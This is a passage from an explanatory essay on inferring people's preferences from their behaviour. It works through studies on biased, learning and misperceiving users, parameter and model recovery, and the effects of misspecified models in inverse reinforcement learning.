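Another example from the blog post shows why that proviso matters. A simple machine presses button 0 until somebody presses a separate switch, after which it presses button 1. We could describe the switch as brain surgery that makes the machine act against its wishes, as a release from social obligations that lets it do what it wants, or as a change in what it enjoys. We know the machine's entire program, but nothing in it favours one of these descriptions over the others.

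The same problem affects judgements about manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding someone's reward as putting them in a situation where their behaviour serves that reward badly. By this definition, a manipulative advertisement overrides the reward of a buyer who didn't want the product. But an observer who infers from the purchase that the buyer wanted the product will conclude that the advertisement didn't override the buyer's reward.

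### Writing the bias into the model

A researcher can make normative assumptions explicit by listing the biases a person may have and inferring from data which ones are present. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs, somewhat random actions and hyperbolic discounting of the future, inferring them together with the person's preferences.

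In their main example, Alice walks towards a vegetarian cafe but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Another branch was closer to where she started. If she wanted a doughnut all along, she walked further than necessary, and if she wanted the cafe, she stopped too soon. A Boltzmann model can only explain her route by treating one of these as a random error.

Hyperbolic discounting can lead Alice to set out for the cafe but stop for a doughnut on the way. In an invented example, a doughnut is worth 10 to her and a meal at the cafe is worth 28, and she divides each value by one plus the number of minutes until she gets it. The nearer doughnut shop is two minutes away, the one on her route to the cafe is three, and the cafe is five. When she sets out, the discounted value of the meal is 28/6, or 4.7, and that of the nearer doughnut is 3.3, so she heads for the cafe. At the door of the second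 shop, the doughnut is worth the full 10 and the meal, still two minutes away, is worth 9.3, so she goes in for the doughnut.

With these distances, she behaves this way if the cafe is worth between 20 and 30. So an observer who knows how she discounts can conclude that she values the cafe two to three times as much as the doughnut, although she ate the doughnut. If she had foreseen her weakness, she could have avoided the shop by taking a seven-minute detour. The cafe would then have been worth 3.5 at the start, still more than 3.3. Evans and colleagues call people who don't foresee their lapses *naive* and people who do *sophisticated*.

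They then gave their program data on three outings by the same person, who ate doughnuts twice and reached the cafe once, by taking a detour. The program estimated a 59 percent probability that this person preferred the cafe. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts, because the person chose them more often. Of 50 people who judged the same outings, 54 percent thought the person preferred the cafe, with a margin of error of 7 points. That is too close to an even split to show that people generally reason like the program, but it suggests that many don't just count choices.

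Agreement with human judges is also a limited standard. It can show that a program shares people's normative assumptions, but not that those assumptions are true of the person being judged. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard is a priority.

Ordinary data seldom reveal as much as Alice's route. Economists have studied this problem for *present bias*, an extra discount on everything that isn't immediate. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, consider people who foresee their own bias. They use exclusion restrictions, typically assumptions that some circumstances affect a person's prospects but not their current reward. The data then usually determine the strength of the bias, but the estimates are imprecise because this kind of evidence captures changes of mind like Alice's poorly. *Identifying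 Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2019) examines when people complete a task. The estimated bias depends on how the researcher assumes the payoff from the task varies, and common assumptions give widely different estimates.

### When a known bias reveals more

A person's bias can make their reward easier to infer if the observer knows what the bias is. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated users who each had one bias, such as planning only a few steps ahead, overestimating their control over events or expecting good luck. They calculated what an ideal observer would conclude about each user's reward.

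In one experiment, simulated drivers had to merge into traffic. Each had one of four reward functions, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whichever reward they had, so an observer learned almost nothing about which one it was. Among drivers who planned only three steps ahead, those who cared most about speed went off the road to overtake, and the others merged. Watching these drivers gave the observer about as much information as narrowing the four possible rewards to two.

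A bias helps in inferring the reward when it makes behaviour vary more with the reward, and inconsistency helps for the same reason. In randomly generated environments, every bias that Chan and colleagues tried, except a distorted perception of gains and losses, was more informative than perfect rationality at some strength.

These gains disappear if the observer assumes the wrong bias. When Chan and colleagues' observer assumed that a biased user was Boltzmann-rational, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the user's behaviour. For example, a short-sighted person takes a small prize nearby because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a large one further off. An observer who thinks they considered both will conclude that the distant prize isn't worth much to them, and will become more confident of this if they do it again.

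In many cases, an observer that knew the type of bias but not its strength did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. This is encouraging, but someone still had to supply the type. Each simulated user also had only one bias, whereas people have a mixture. Some researchers have tried to learn the planner from data instead, but this also requires a starting assumption, for example that the planner is close to Boltzmann-rational.

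### Users who are still learning

People also choose badly because they haven't yet found out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can infer from the choices of someone who is still learning their own preferences.

Whether a user's biases and values can be told apart depends on how the person learns. A common assumption is that the learner has *no regret*, meaning that their average shortfall compared with always making the best choice shrinks towards zero. This doesn't show how the other options compare. A viewer who watches only thrillers has no regret whether they love thrillers and find everything else boring or like everything equally. In the long run, an observer can do nearly as well as the viewer by guessing that the viewer's last choice is their favourite. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues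 prove that no method is guaranteed to learn how much the viewer likes the other options.

Someone whose choices gradually settle into the Boltzmann pattern reveals more, because they keep choosing less-preferred options at rates that depend on how much they like them. An observer can estimate differences in liking by counting how often the person chooses each option and taking logarithms. Suppose a viewer likes thrillers better than comedies by 1, at a temperature of 1, but doesn't know this at first and picks at random for 100 evenings. After that, they watch a thriller 73 percent of the time. The early random choices affect the estimate less as more evenings are counted. On average, an observer who counts every evening would estimate the gap at about 0.89 after 1,000 evenings and 0.99 after 10,000 evenings, or about 27 years.

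Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer's average error shrinks in this way if the person learns fast enough, though the guarantee is weak for options the person rarely chooses. They conjecture, but don't prove, a further guarantee on how closely the observer can match the person's choice probabilities. The observer also needs to know the temperature. When there are several states, the method recovers Q-values but not the rewards behind them, so it couldn't distinguish the swimmer from the bus enthusiast.

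### Users who misperceive what happens

A user who misperceives the results of their choices may never learn the truth about their own tastes, unlike the viewer who likes thrillers, who eventually does. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who choose repeatedly among several options, each of which succeeds with a fixed probability μ. The user starts with a belief about each option's success rate and revises it after every result. To choose, the user draws a success rate for each option from these beliefs and takes the option with the highest draw, which is called Thompson sampling. The observer sees the user's choices but not their results.

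Some of these users misperceive results in a fixed way. They register a real success as a success with probability u, and a real failure as a success with probability v. (An unbiased user has u = 1 and v = 0.) An option therefore appears to succeed at the rate

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

In one simulation, u is 0.75 and v is 0.15. An option that succeeds 60 percent of the time then appears to succeed 51 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.51). The rates for all four options are as follows.

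| Option | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real success rate (μ) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Rate the biased user registers (ν) | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.36 |

An unbiased user could make the same choices in a world where the options really do succeed at the rates in the bottom row. This user would register successes just as often as the biased user does, and so would form the same beliefs and choose each option with the same probability. Biechy and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of rounds, provided that both users start with the same beliefs and choose in the same way. An observer who initially gives each explanation a 50 percent chance will still do so after seeing a million choices.

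They also trained classifiers to predict, from 500 choices, which of the two kinds of user had made them. Accuracy was 0.500 in the setting with these values of u and v, and ranged from 0.495 to 0.503 across six settings. The theorem already implies that no classifier can do better than chance, so the experiment mainly confirms that the simulation was set up correctly.

In the table, the misperception brings the success rates closer together but keeps their order, so an observer who assumed the user's favourite option was the best would be right. In another of the six settings, u = 0.30 and v = 0.80, so an option that succeeds 80 percent of the time appears to succeed 40 percent of the time, and one that succeeds 20 percent of the time appears to succeed 70 percent. This user will come to prefer the worst option, and the observer will think it is the best.

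The theorem assumes that the observer doesn't see results. When Biechy and colleagues let an observer see the real successes and failures, it could tell the users apart. A fitness app that measures whether a training plan worked is therefore better placed to distinguish users than a video app. With videos, it isn't clear what misperceiving a success would mean. A patient can be wrong about whether a medicine worked, but someone who thinks they are enjoying a film probably is. Whether such a viewer has a bias or just unusual tastes depends on who decides what counts as a success, which is again a normative assumption.

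### Making the user fail on purpose

In confirmation bias, the misperception depends on what the user already believes. Biechy and colleagues simulate users who are more likely to register an option's failures as successes the more confident they are that the option is good. Some of these users get stuck permanently on an inferior option. In one simulation with four options, the biased users' losses relative to always choosing the best option were 17 times those of unbiased users after 1,000 rounds.

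Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer can detect a strong bias of this kind by repeatedly making an option fail when the user is confident about it. In their main test, the user begins by expecting this option to succeed 83 percent of the time and the two alternatives 33 and 38 percent of the time. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased user expects the option to succeed only 23 percent of the time and usually chooses an alternative. A biased user who has registered all 16 failures as successes expects it to succeed 95 percent of the time and keeps choosing it.

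If the observer can also force the user to keep choosing the option during the test, 16 rounds are enough for 90 percent separation between the two kinds of user, which means that a guess based on the user's behaviour is right 95 percent of the time. If the user chooses freely and the observer only makes the option fail when they pick it, the test takes 27 rounds. Unbiased users then face about 10 forced failures instead of 16, because they soon stop choosing the option.

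The simulated bias was extreme. A user with 83 percent confidence notices about one forced failure in 3,600, according to the formula Biechy and colleagues used. With a weaker bias, where the user at first notices about one in nine, the forced-choice test took 24 rounds to reach 90 percent separation, and the free-choice test hadn't reached it after 600. When a small language model, Qwen3-4B, played the user, it reported at most 35 percent of failures as successes, a much milder bias than either. Nobody has yet measured the size of this bias in people taking the test.

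Forced failures may not reveal a fixed misperception. If v is 0, the user overlooks some successes but never mistakes a failure for a success. This user and the unbiased user who makes identical choices then see each forced failure the same way, so they lower their expectations of the option at the same rate. If v is above 0, the biased user sees some of the forced failures as successes, and the two users' beliefs diverge. But Biechy and colleagues haven't shown how long it would take to see this difference in the users' choices, and with the values in the table it could be hard to see. Even after endless forced failures, the biased user would still expect the option to succeed 15 percent of the time, but every alternative appears to succeed at least 27 percent of the time, so both users would abandon the option.

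It also remains unproved whether an observer could detect confirmation bias without interfering. The proof that choices alone reveal nothing covers only fixed misperception.

Biechy and colleagues reject using such tests on real users and say that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited. Sixteen failures in a row would frustrate people and drive many of them away. The test could also wrongly label someone as biased when their confidence was justified. A regular customer who gets sixteen bad coffees may keep coming back out of habit, because they like the staff, or because they know the cafe is usually good. Even a correct diagnosis wouldn't cure the bias or make the user better off. For research on people, Biechy and colleagues recommend low-stakes studies in which consenting participants can check the evidence against their beliefs for themselves.

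## How well are known parameters recovered in simulation?

A proof that behaviour determines a parameter assumes unlimited data. Researchers use the generate-and-fit test described earlier, which cognitive scientists call *parameter recovery*, to find out how accurately a fitting method estimates parameters from the amount of data they can collect. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, advise researchers to run this test before drawing conclusions from any estimate. They call success a best-case scenario because the simulated users behave exactly as the fitted model assumes. If the estimates are poor even then, the likely causes are an experiment that yields too little information or bugs in the code, which they say are fairly common in their experience.

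### A gambler with two slot machines

Their running example is a gambler who chooses 1,000 times between two slot machines. One pays out on 20 percent of plays and the other on 80 percent, but the gambler has to discover this. They keep an estimate of what each machine pays, and after every play they revise the estimate for the machine they used:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (payout − old estimate)

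The payout is 1 or 0. A gambler with a learning rate near 1 relies on the last result, while one with a learning rate near 0 updates their estimates slowly. Gamblers choose by the Boltzmann formula, and those with a higher rationality coefficient pick the machine with the higher estimate more consistently.

Wilson and Collins simulated 1,000 gamblers with different learning rates and coefficients, then fitted the model to each gambler's choices. The estimates mostly agreed well with the true values. Agreement was best for coefficients between 1 and 10. Outside that range, the estimates of the learning rate got worse too.

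Once a gambler has learned roughly what the two machines pay, their estimates for the two differ by about 0.6. With a coefficient of 20, the log odds of picking the better machine are 20 × 0.6 = 12, so they pick the worse one about once in 160,000 plays. With a coefficient of 40 they almost never pick it, so 1,000 plays are too few to distinguish a coefficient of 20 from one of 40. With a coefficient of 0.1, they pick the better machine 51 or 52 percent of the time, so their choices reveal almost nothing about what they have learned or how fast.

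How well a method recovers known parameters depends on which users the researcher simulates. Wilson and Collins recommend matching the range of parameters to values already fitted to real people, or simulating as wide a range as possible if the model is new. *Increased generalisation in trait anxiety is driven by aversive value transfer* follows this advice, using simulated participants whose parameters fell between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the values fitted to real participants.

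### What a correlation leaves out

Researchers usually summarise recovery by the correlation between true and estimated parameter values. *Statistical learning shapes pain perception and prediction independently of external cues* uses a rule of thumb that rates correlations below 0.5 as poor, 0.5 to 0.75 as fair, 0.75 to 0.9 as good and above 0.9 as excellent.

Labels such as "good" and "poor" can mislead, because the correlation between true and recovered values depends on how much the simulated users differ. Suppose a method's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the true values have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is 0.89, which counts as good. If the true values have a standard deviation of 0.25, the same errors give a correlation of 0.45, which counts as poor. A researcher who simulates users who vary more than real people do will therefore get a higher correlation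 than the method would achieve with real users.

A correlation also does not measure *bias*, a consistent tendency to estimate too high or too low. If every estimate were double the true value, the correlation would still be 1. Wilson and Collins therefore recommend plotting the estimates against the true values, which also shows whether recovery works in only part of the range.

Their other check is for trade-offs between parameters. If the simulated users' learning rates and coefficients are unrelated but the estimates are correlated, the fitting method is offsetting an error in one parameter with an error in the other. If a researcher later finds the same correlation in estimates from real people, it may come from the fitting method rather than from the people.

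### Too little data, or the wrong kind

Suppose each gambler plays only twice and begins with both estimates at zero. The first choice is a coin toss. If it loses, both estimates stay at zero, so the second choice is a coin toss too. If it wins, the estimate for that machine rises to the learning rate, and the log odds of playing it again equal the learning rate times the coefficient. A slow but consistent learner (learning rate 0.1, coefficient 5) and a fast but erratic one (0.5 and 1) both play it again 62 percent of the time. A researcher could not tell them apart from any number of such sessions, because the choice probabilities depend only on the product of the two parameters.

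A third play makes both parameters identifiable. After two wins on the same machine, the slow learner plays it again 72 percent of the time and the fast one 68 percent. The difference is so small that a researcher would need roughly a thousand sessions that began with two wins to be fairly sure of it. After several hundred plays, the slow learner picks the better machine roughly 95 percent of the time and the fast one roughly 65 percent, so a single long session is enough to tell them apart.

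Researchers can tell these situations apart in simulation because they can generate as much data as they like. Ten times as many sessions will cut the typical error to about a third if the problem was too little data, but won't reduce it if the data don't identify the parameter. Recovery can also fail because the search for the best fit stops at a setting that fits better than its neighbours but isn't the best overall. Wilson and Collins recommend restarting the search from many random points.

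Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, had both kinds of problem when they estimated how much people care about a stranger's payoff. Some of their participants had to predict another person's choices. A wrong prediction might mean that the participant was inconsistent or expected the other person to be. There were too few games to tell these apart, so they used a single temperature for both. Most of the formulas they tried also had the ambiguity of scale described earlier, which more games wouldn't remove. They added a small penalty for large parameters, which made the search settle on one of the many answers that fitted equally well.

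### Which model wins?

*Model recovery* drops the assumption, made so far, that the researcher knows which model produced the data. The researcher generates data from each of several rival models, fits all of them to every dataset, and counts how often the true one scores best.

Wilson and Collins did this with five models of the gambler. One pressed buttons at random, one repeated wins and switched after losses, one learned as described above, one formed habits regardless of what the machines paid, and one combined learning with habit. They chose between the models using a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. When the simulated gamblers could be very inconsistent, this method picked the random model every time that model had generated the data, but picked the combined model only 30 percent of the time that model had generated the data.

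With real people, the researcher knows which model won but not which one is true, so it matters more how likely the winning model is to have produced the data. If all five models were equally common, a win for the random model meant only a 54 percent chance that it had produced the data, because erratic learners also look random and the penalty favours the simplest model. A win for the combined model meant a 97 percent chance, even though that model was the hardest to recover. Making the gamblers more consistent made all five models easier to tell apart. In the anxiety study, the two main competing models won in 104 and 101 of the 120 datasets that each had generated.

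A model can also fit choices better than its rivals and still fail to reproduce the main feature of the behaviour. Wilson and Collins retell an example from Palminteri and colleagues, in which a simulated learner chooses between two options, and the better one becomes the worse one partway through. A habit model that ignores rewards fits the learner's choices better than a model that repeats a choice after a win and switches after a loss, because the learner tends to repeat choices. But the fitted habit model never adapts to the change when it is run on the task. Wilson and Collins recommend simulating the task with any winning model to check whether it reproduces the patterns the researcher set out to explain.

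### Travellers who learn about a route

*A Bayesian latent class reinforcement learning framework*, the travel study mentioned earlier, models drivers who choose between a route that always takes five minutes and one that takes either two or seven. It sorts drivers into classes, each with its own learning rate, initial expectation and sensitivity to expected travel time. The 100 synthetic datasets copied the real study, with 83 people making 20 choices each, half in a driving simulator and half in a questionnaire.

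With two classes of drivers, the correlations between true and estimated values were about 0.95 for initial expectations, 0.88 to 0.92 for learning rates, and 0.78 to 0.89 for sensitivities. Parameters linking a driver's class to things like age and income had the lowest correlations, at 0.68 to 0.85. With a single class, every correlation was at least 0.94.

These results are good, but one is weaker than it looks. For one class's sensitivity in the driving simulator, the correlation of 0.78 implies that the estimates could account for 61 percent of the variation in the true values after a suitable correction. Without it, they account for 42 percent. The average bias is close to zero, so the estimates must be systematically too high for some users and too low for others, with the errors cancelling in the average.

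The test also differs materially from the real analysis. The simulated drivers came from a two-class model with 18 parameters, whereas the preferred model of the real drivers has three classes and 30 parameters. In the third class, which covers 29 percent of real drivers, the fitted sensitivities are 0.25 in the simulator and 0.14 in the questionnaire. The simulated drivers' sensitivities were spread evenly between 0.1 and 2, so only about 8 percent were below 0.25. At a sensitivity of 0.14, expecting to save two minutes raises an otherwise indifferent driver's probability of choosing the faster option from 50 to 57 percent, so these drivers' choices reveal little about how they learn. The paper describes its learning-rate estimate for this class as imprecise.

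### From one parameter to nine

Stanley and colleagues tested how recovery changes as a model grows. In their game, a chooser picks between two ways of paying themselves and a stranger, such as 4 for the chooser and 1 for the stranger, or 3 each. Someone who takes 3 each may be generous or may feel guilty about being ahead. They compared 526 formulas for what choosers value. The winning formula has seven parameters: weights for self-interest, altruism, envy and guilt, and three exponents that set how quickly each concern grows with the amounts at stake.

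The researchers simulated 73 choosers playing 60 games each, as in the real experiment, using the best formula of each size from one parameter to nine. The average correlation between true and recovered parameter values was 0.97 with one parameter, 0.90 with three, 0.63 with seven and 0.44 with nine. In the seven-parameter model, it was 0.86 for altruism and 0.60 for guilt, but only 0.39 for the self-interest exponent. This model best described the participants, but 60 games weren't enough to estimate all its parameters accurately. The simulated choosers' altruism weights were spread evenly from −1 to 1, about twice as widely as the weights fitted to real people.

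A second test dealt with the range problem. The researchers generated new choices from the values fitted to the 73 real participants, treating those values as the truth. They repeated this 20 times (16, according to a caption) and compared the average estimates with the true averages. The average altruism exponent, for instance, was recovered almost exactly, but averages can be accurate even when individual estimates are poor, because errors in opposite directions cancel.

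In simulation, the fitted altruism weights were on average 0.18 standard deviations too low, an error Stanley and colleagues call acceptable. The standard deviation was 0.27, so the error is about 0.05, which is small compared with the differences between people but about as large as the average weight fitted to real participants. Simulated people who cared a little about the stranger's payoff were therefore fitted, on average, as indifferent to it. If the fit to real people was off by the same amount, their average altruism was about twice what the paper reports. The paper's headline figure, that people weigh their own payoff roughly nine times as heavily as a stranger's, is a separate calculation. It averages the individual ratios of 30 participants, after leaving out people with a negative weight on either payoff, so it doesn't describe the whole group.

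The paper also reports that real choosers with a higher self-interest weight had a lower self-interest exponent (a correlation of −0.45). This may be true of people, but a trade-off between the two parameters would also produce it, because a larger weight and a smaller exponent partly cancel. The researchers also rescaled each person's parameters to add up to one before computing the correlation, which tends to lower correlations.

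### Learning the planner from data

In all of these tests, a researcher specified how users decide and estimated only a few numbers. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) asked whether a neural network could learn the whole decision process instead. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. A program that attributes this behaviour to impatience might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

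The simulated users moved around 14-by-14 grids with walls, where seven squares carried a reward or a penalty and a step sometimes moved the user sideways. One kind of user planned perfectly. Two discounted the future hyperbolically, one naive about its future lapses and the other sophisticated. One looked only a few steps ahead, one underestimated the risk of slipping, and one overestimated it. Each also had a version with Boltzmann noise, making 12 kinds in all.

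The network took in a map and its rewards and returned a policy. Any reward fits any behaviour if the planner is unrestricted, so the researchers assumed that a user plans in the same way on every similar map. They then tried two ways of narrowing the possible explanations of the user's behaviour.

- In the first, the program knew the rewards on 7,000 of the 8,000 maps. It learned the planner from those and used it to infer the rewards on the other 1,000.
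- In the second, it knew none of the rewards. It first trained the network to imitate simulated optimal users, and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the 8,000 observed policies.

For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained the same network only on optimal users, or only on Boltzmann-rational ones, and used it to infer rewards. They scored each method by planning perfectly for the inferred rewards and measuring how much of the attainable true reward the plan earned. The table gives each method's average score for the noiseless users, the noisy users, and all 12.

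| Method | Noiseless users | Noisy users | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the user is optimal | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Learn both, from a near-optimal start | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |

Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average, but much of the gain came from not having to know in advance whether the user was noisy. A researcher who knew which users were noisy, and assumed Boltzmann rationality for them and optimality for the rest, would have averaged 85.7 percent. Learning the planner and the rewards together improved on this by less than a percentage point, and learning the planner from known rewards improved on it by about four. The larger improvement came mainly from the noisy hyperbolic discounters, for whom learning from known rewards scored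 over 98 percent and the Boltzmann assumption about 76.

The score is also lenient, because a method can do well without learning what squares other than the best one are worth. Shah and colleagues suggest that as long as a biased user eventually reaches the best square, a program that assumes the user acts optimally can identify that square, then earn most of the reward by going there and staying.

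### Good predictions from wrong rewards

When the researchers left out the near-optimal start and learned the planner and the rewards together from scratch, the inferred rewards earned 2.6 percent of what was attainable. Yet the same method predicted what users would do on new maps, with the same rewards but different walls, better than any other method tested. The table gives both scores for the optimal user, including those for a version in which the researchers replaced the network with an exact planning calculation.

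| Method | Share of attainable reward | Actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learn both, from a near-optimal start | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learn both, from scratch | 2.6% | 72.4% |

(The paper's text gives 86.2 percent for learning both from a near-optimal start. Its full results list that figure under a variant that alternates between adjusting the planner and adjusting the rewards.)

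A planner and a set of rewards learned together only have to predict the user's behaviour correctly in combination. For example, both could be reversed, as with the parent who hates their children but acts against that hatred. The predictions would be perfect, but an assistant guided by these rewards would steer the user away from the square they liked best. The errors in the experiment were probably messier than a full reversal, which would usually score well below zero.

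With real users, a researcher can measure only prediction accuracy (the right-hand column). A researcher who chose the method with the best predictions here would have chosen the one that recovered the rewards least accurately. The exact planner recovered the rewards almost perfectly, but its predictions were the worst, barely better than guessing among the five possible actions.

The exact planner's success also depended on the optimal user acting without noise. With Boltzmann noise, it earned 8.7 percent instead of 98.1, probably because it treated accidental steps as deliberate. The neural network that assumed optimality earned 8.5 percent on the same noisy user, so the problem was the assumption rather than the precision of the planning.

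Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from using an approximate planner far outweighs the benefit of learning biases, but their figures support a weaker claim. Although the exact planner was about ten points better on optimal users, it averaged 71.9 percent across all 12 kinds of user, well below either learning method. They didn't test an exact planner that allowed for the right amount of noise, which would have been the fairest comparison.

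### What has changed since 2019

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, reran the grid experiment with a simpler method. Their network trains on examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind them, and learns to predict rewards directly from behaviour, without learning a planner. It earned close to the maximum reward for all 12 kinds of user, and always matched or beat the method that learns a planner from known rewards. They suspect the earlier method did worse because it had to learn a planner and then work backwards from it to the rewards. The new result removes, at least on Shah and colleagues' own test, a difficulty they expected to last for the foreseeable future.

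The new method also works on simulated robot arms. In one task the arm had to pick up an object and put it somewhere, but in the demonstrations it only reached towards the goal and never touched the object. A robot trained on the inferred rewards still covered 82 percent of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90 percent when trained on the true rewards.

The method needs many training tasks with known rewards. When the demonstrations circled the wrong spot, cutting the number of training tasks from 1,280 to 80 reduced the score on the same task from 78 percent to 50 percent. A simulator supplies such tasks automatically. With real people, a researcher would have to assign the rewards, as in the delivery game, or find out what people want in some other way.

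Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with enough data their method gives the best possible answer for the mix of users it was trained on. When the same behaviour can come from different rewards, that answer is an average that depends on which training users the researcher chose. Suppose half of the training users were swimmers, who value the bus ride at −8 and the swim at 10, and half were bus enthusiasts, who value them at 1 and 0. If the data came only from Fridays when the pool never closes, the method would estimate −3.5 and 5 for everyone, which is wrong for both groups. If nine in ten training users were swimmers, it would estimate −7.1 and 9.

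Other researchers have gone back to writing the bias into the model. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, simulated users who navigate with a fading memory, and recovered the strength of each user's memory from fewer than 100 steps. Because the researchers had written forgetting into the model, their program had to estimate only how much each user forgets. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that earlier methods for learning people's shortcomings assume that a person's policy stays fixed, which excludes anyone who is still learning.

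### When the generator and the model agree

Stanley and colleagues tested recovery on simulated people who chose according to the formula being fitted. When they compared that formula with a rival for each of the 73 real participants, the rival fitted 37 of them better. In the rival formula, people judge a payoff by whether it is above or below a reference point of 3, and may weigh losses and gains differently. The recovery correlations don't show how accurate the seven estimates are for those 37 people, or what "guilt" measures in someone who doesn't choose according to the first formula.

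A researcher can find out how much such a mismatch matters by simulating data that deliberately violate the model's assumptions. Wilson and Collins simulated gamblers who preferred the left or right machine regardless of its payout, then fitted the original model, which has no parameter for that preference. The estimates of both the learning rate and the rationality coefficient became much worse, because the model could fit a steady side preference only as inconsistent choice. Adding one parameter for the preference largely corrected the estimates.

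More data would not have corrected these estimates. When no setting of a model's parameters matches the user, adding data makes the estimate converge on a pseudo-true value, the one that comes closest to reproducing the user's behaviour. Wilson and Collins knew which parameter to add because they had built the response bias into the simulation themselves.

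## What does an estimate mean when no user fits the model?

A person who discounts hyperbolically has no constant discount factor. A program that fits one to their behaviour will still return a number, and more data will only make it more precise, but it isn't obvious what the number refers to.

The econometrician Halbert White worked this out in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982). Maximum likelihood picks the parameters that make the observed choices most probable. As the data grow, this amounts to minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the real choice probabilities, p, and the model's, q:

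D(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log( p(a) / q(a) )

The sum runs over the possible choices. The divergence is zero when p and q agree, and very large when people often do things that the model treats as nearly impossible. The parameter value with the smallest divergence is called the pseudo-true value, and it may not describe any real user.

### An average viewer who doesn't exist

Suppose a streaming service offers a thriller and a comedy every evening. Half of its viewers pick the thriller 99 percent of the time, and the other half pick it 1 percent of the time. A model that gives everyone the same tastes will converge on a 50 percent chance of the thriller, which means a gap of 0 between the two Q values. At a temperature of 1, the real gaps are 4.6 for the first group and −4.6 for the second. The estimate describes a viewer with no preference between the two films, and the service has no such viewers.

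If the service sees each viewer only once, the mistake can't be detected from the data. Half of all choices are thrillers, the model predicts half, and the divergence is zero. With two choices per viewer, the mistake is detectable, because the model predicts that half of the viewers will pick the same genre twice, when in fact 98 percent of viewers do. The travel study described earlier guards against this by sorting drivers into classes, though the drivers in a class still share one set of learning parameters.

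### A discount factor that depends on the questions

The model can also fail to fit a single person. Suppose someone prefers 100 today to 110 tomorrow, but prefers 110 in 31 days to 100 in 30 days. With a constant daily discount factor d, the first choice requires 110d to be less than 100, so d must be below 0.909. The second requires d to be above 0.909, because the 30 extra days reduce both amounts by the same factor.

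A model that allows for inconsistency will still produce an estimate. Suppose it assumes that the odds of taking the earlier payment are the ratio of the two discounted amounts, raised to the 20th power:

odds of taking the earlier payment = (100 / 110d)²⁰

The model makes the same prediction for both questions, so at best it can match how often the person takes the earlier payment overall. That overall rate depends on how many questions of each kind the researcher asks.

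| Share of questions about today and tomorrow | Estimated daily discount factor | Implied value today of 100 in a week |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.848 | 32 |
| 50% | 0.909 | 51 |
| 20% | 0.974 | 83 |

Every row describes the same person, who always answers consistently. With a million answers, a researcher could report any of these discount factors with a tiny margin of error. If the person divides each amount by one plus the delay in days, then 100 in a week is worth 12.5 to them today, which is outside the range of the table.

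### When a wrong model is good enough

A wrong model can still lead to correct answers to some questions. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) examine when a reward learned with the wrong model of behaviour is still usable, assuming unlimited data. Their looser standard requires the learned reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, and their stricter standard requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

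A researcher who fits the Boltzmann formula will meet the looser standard if, in every state, the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. Beyond that, the pattern of mistakes doesn't matter. Suppose a viewer would be better off stopping, and does stop on 60 percent of nights, but gives in to an impulse to keep watching on the rest. The model treats the impulses as random error and gets the size of the preference wrong, but it correctly ranks stopping above watching. The stuck viewer, who has had enough but continues three times out of four, doesn't meet the condition, and the model would rank watching above stopping.

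Under the stricter standard, the researcher may be wrong only about the temperature. A researcher who assumes perfectly optimal behaviour has no room for error under either standard. This is a good reason to allow for some noise even when a user seems very consistent.

The looser condition covers random slips and mild biases. It excludes people who usually do what is worse for them, such as addicts and habitual procrastinators, for whom the difference between what they want and what they do matters most. A researcher also cannot check the condition from behaviour alone, because that would require knowing which actions are best.

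### A discount factor wrong by one hundredth

These guarantees also require the researcher to know the person's discount factor and where each action leads. In the 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate proved that even a slight error in either removes the guarantee of getting exactly the right optimal policies. They expected that small errors would at least lead to similar policies, but *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed that this isn't guaranteed either.

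Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. The measure removes anything that doesn't affect how a reward ranks policies, such as shaping terms and overall scale, then compares what is left. A distance of 0 means the two rewards rank policies the same way, and 1 means they rank them in opposite order. Skalse and Abate prove that however small the error in the discount factor, no distance below 0.5 between the learned reward and the true one can be guaranteed. Almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart, so in the worst case the learned reward is no closer to the true one than a reward picked at random.

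The swimmer shows how this can happen. Suppose the person's discount factor is 0.89, but the researcher believes it is 0.9. The person goes to the pool 73 percent of the time, so Q(go) = 1, and the researcher looks for values of the ride and the swim that give Q(go) = 1 with a discount factor of 0.9. Many pairs do, including these two.

| Ride | Swim | Q(go) at 0.9 | Q(go) at 0.89 |
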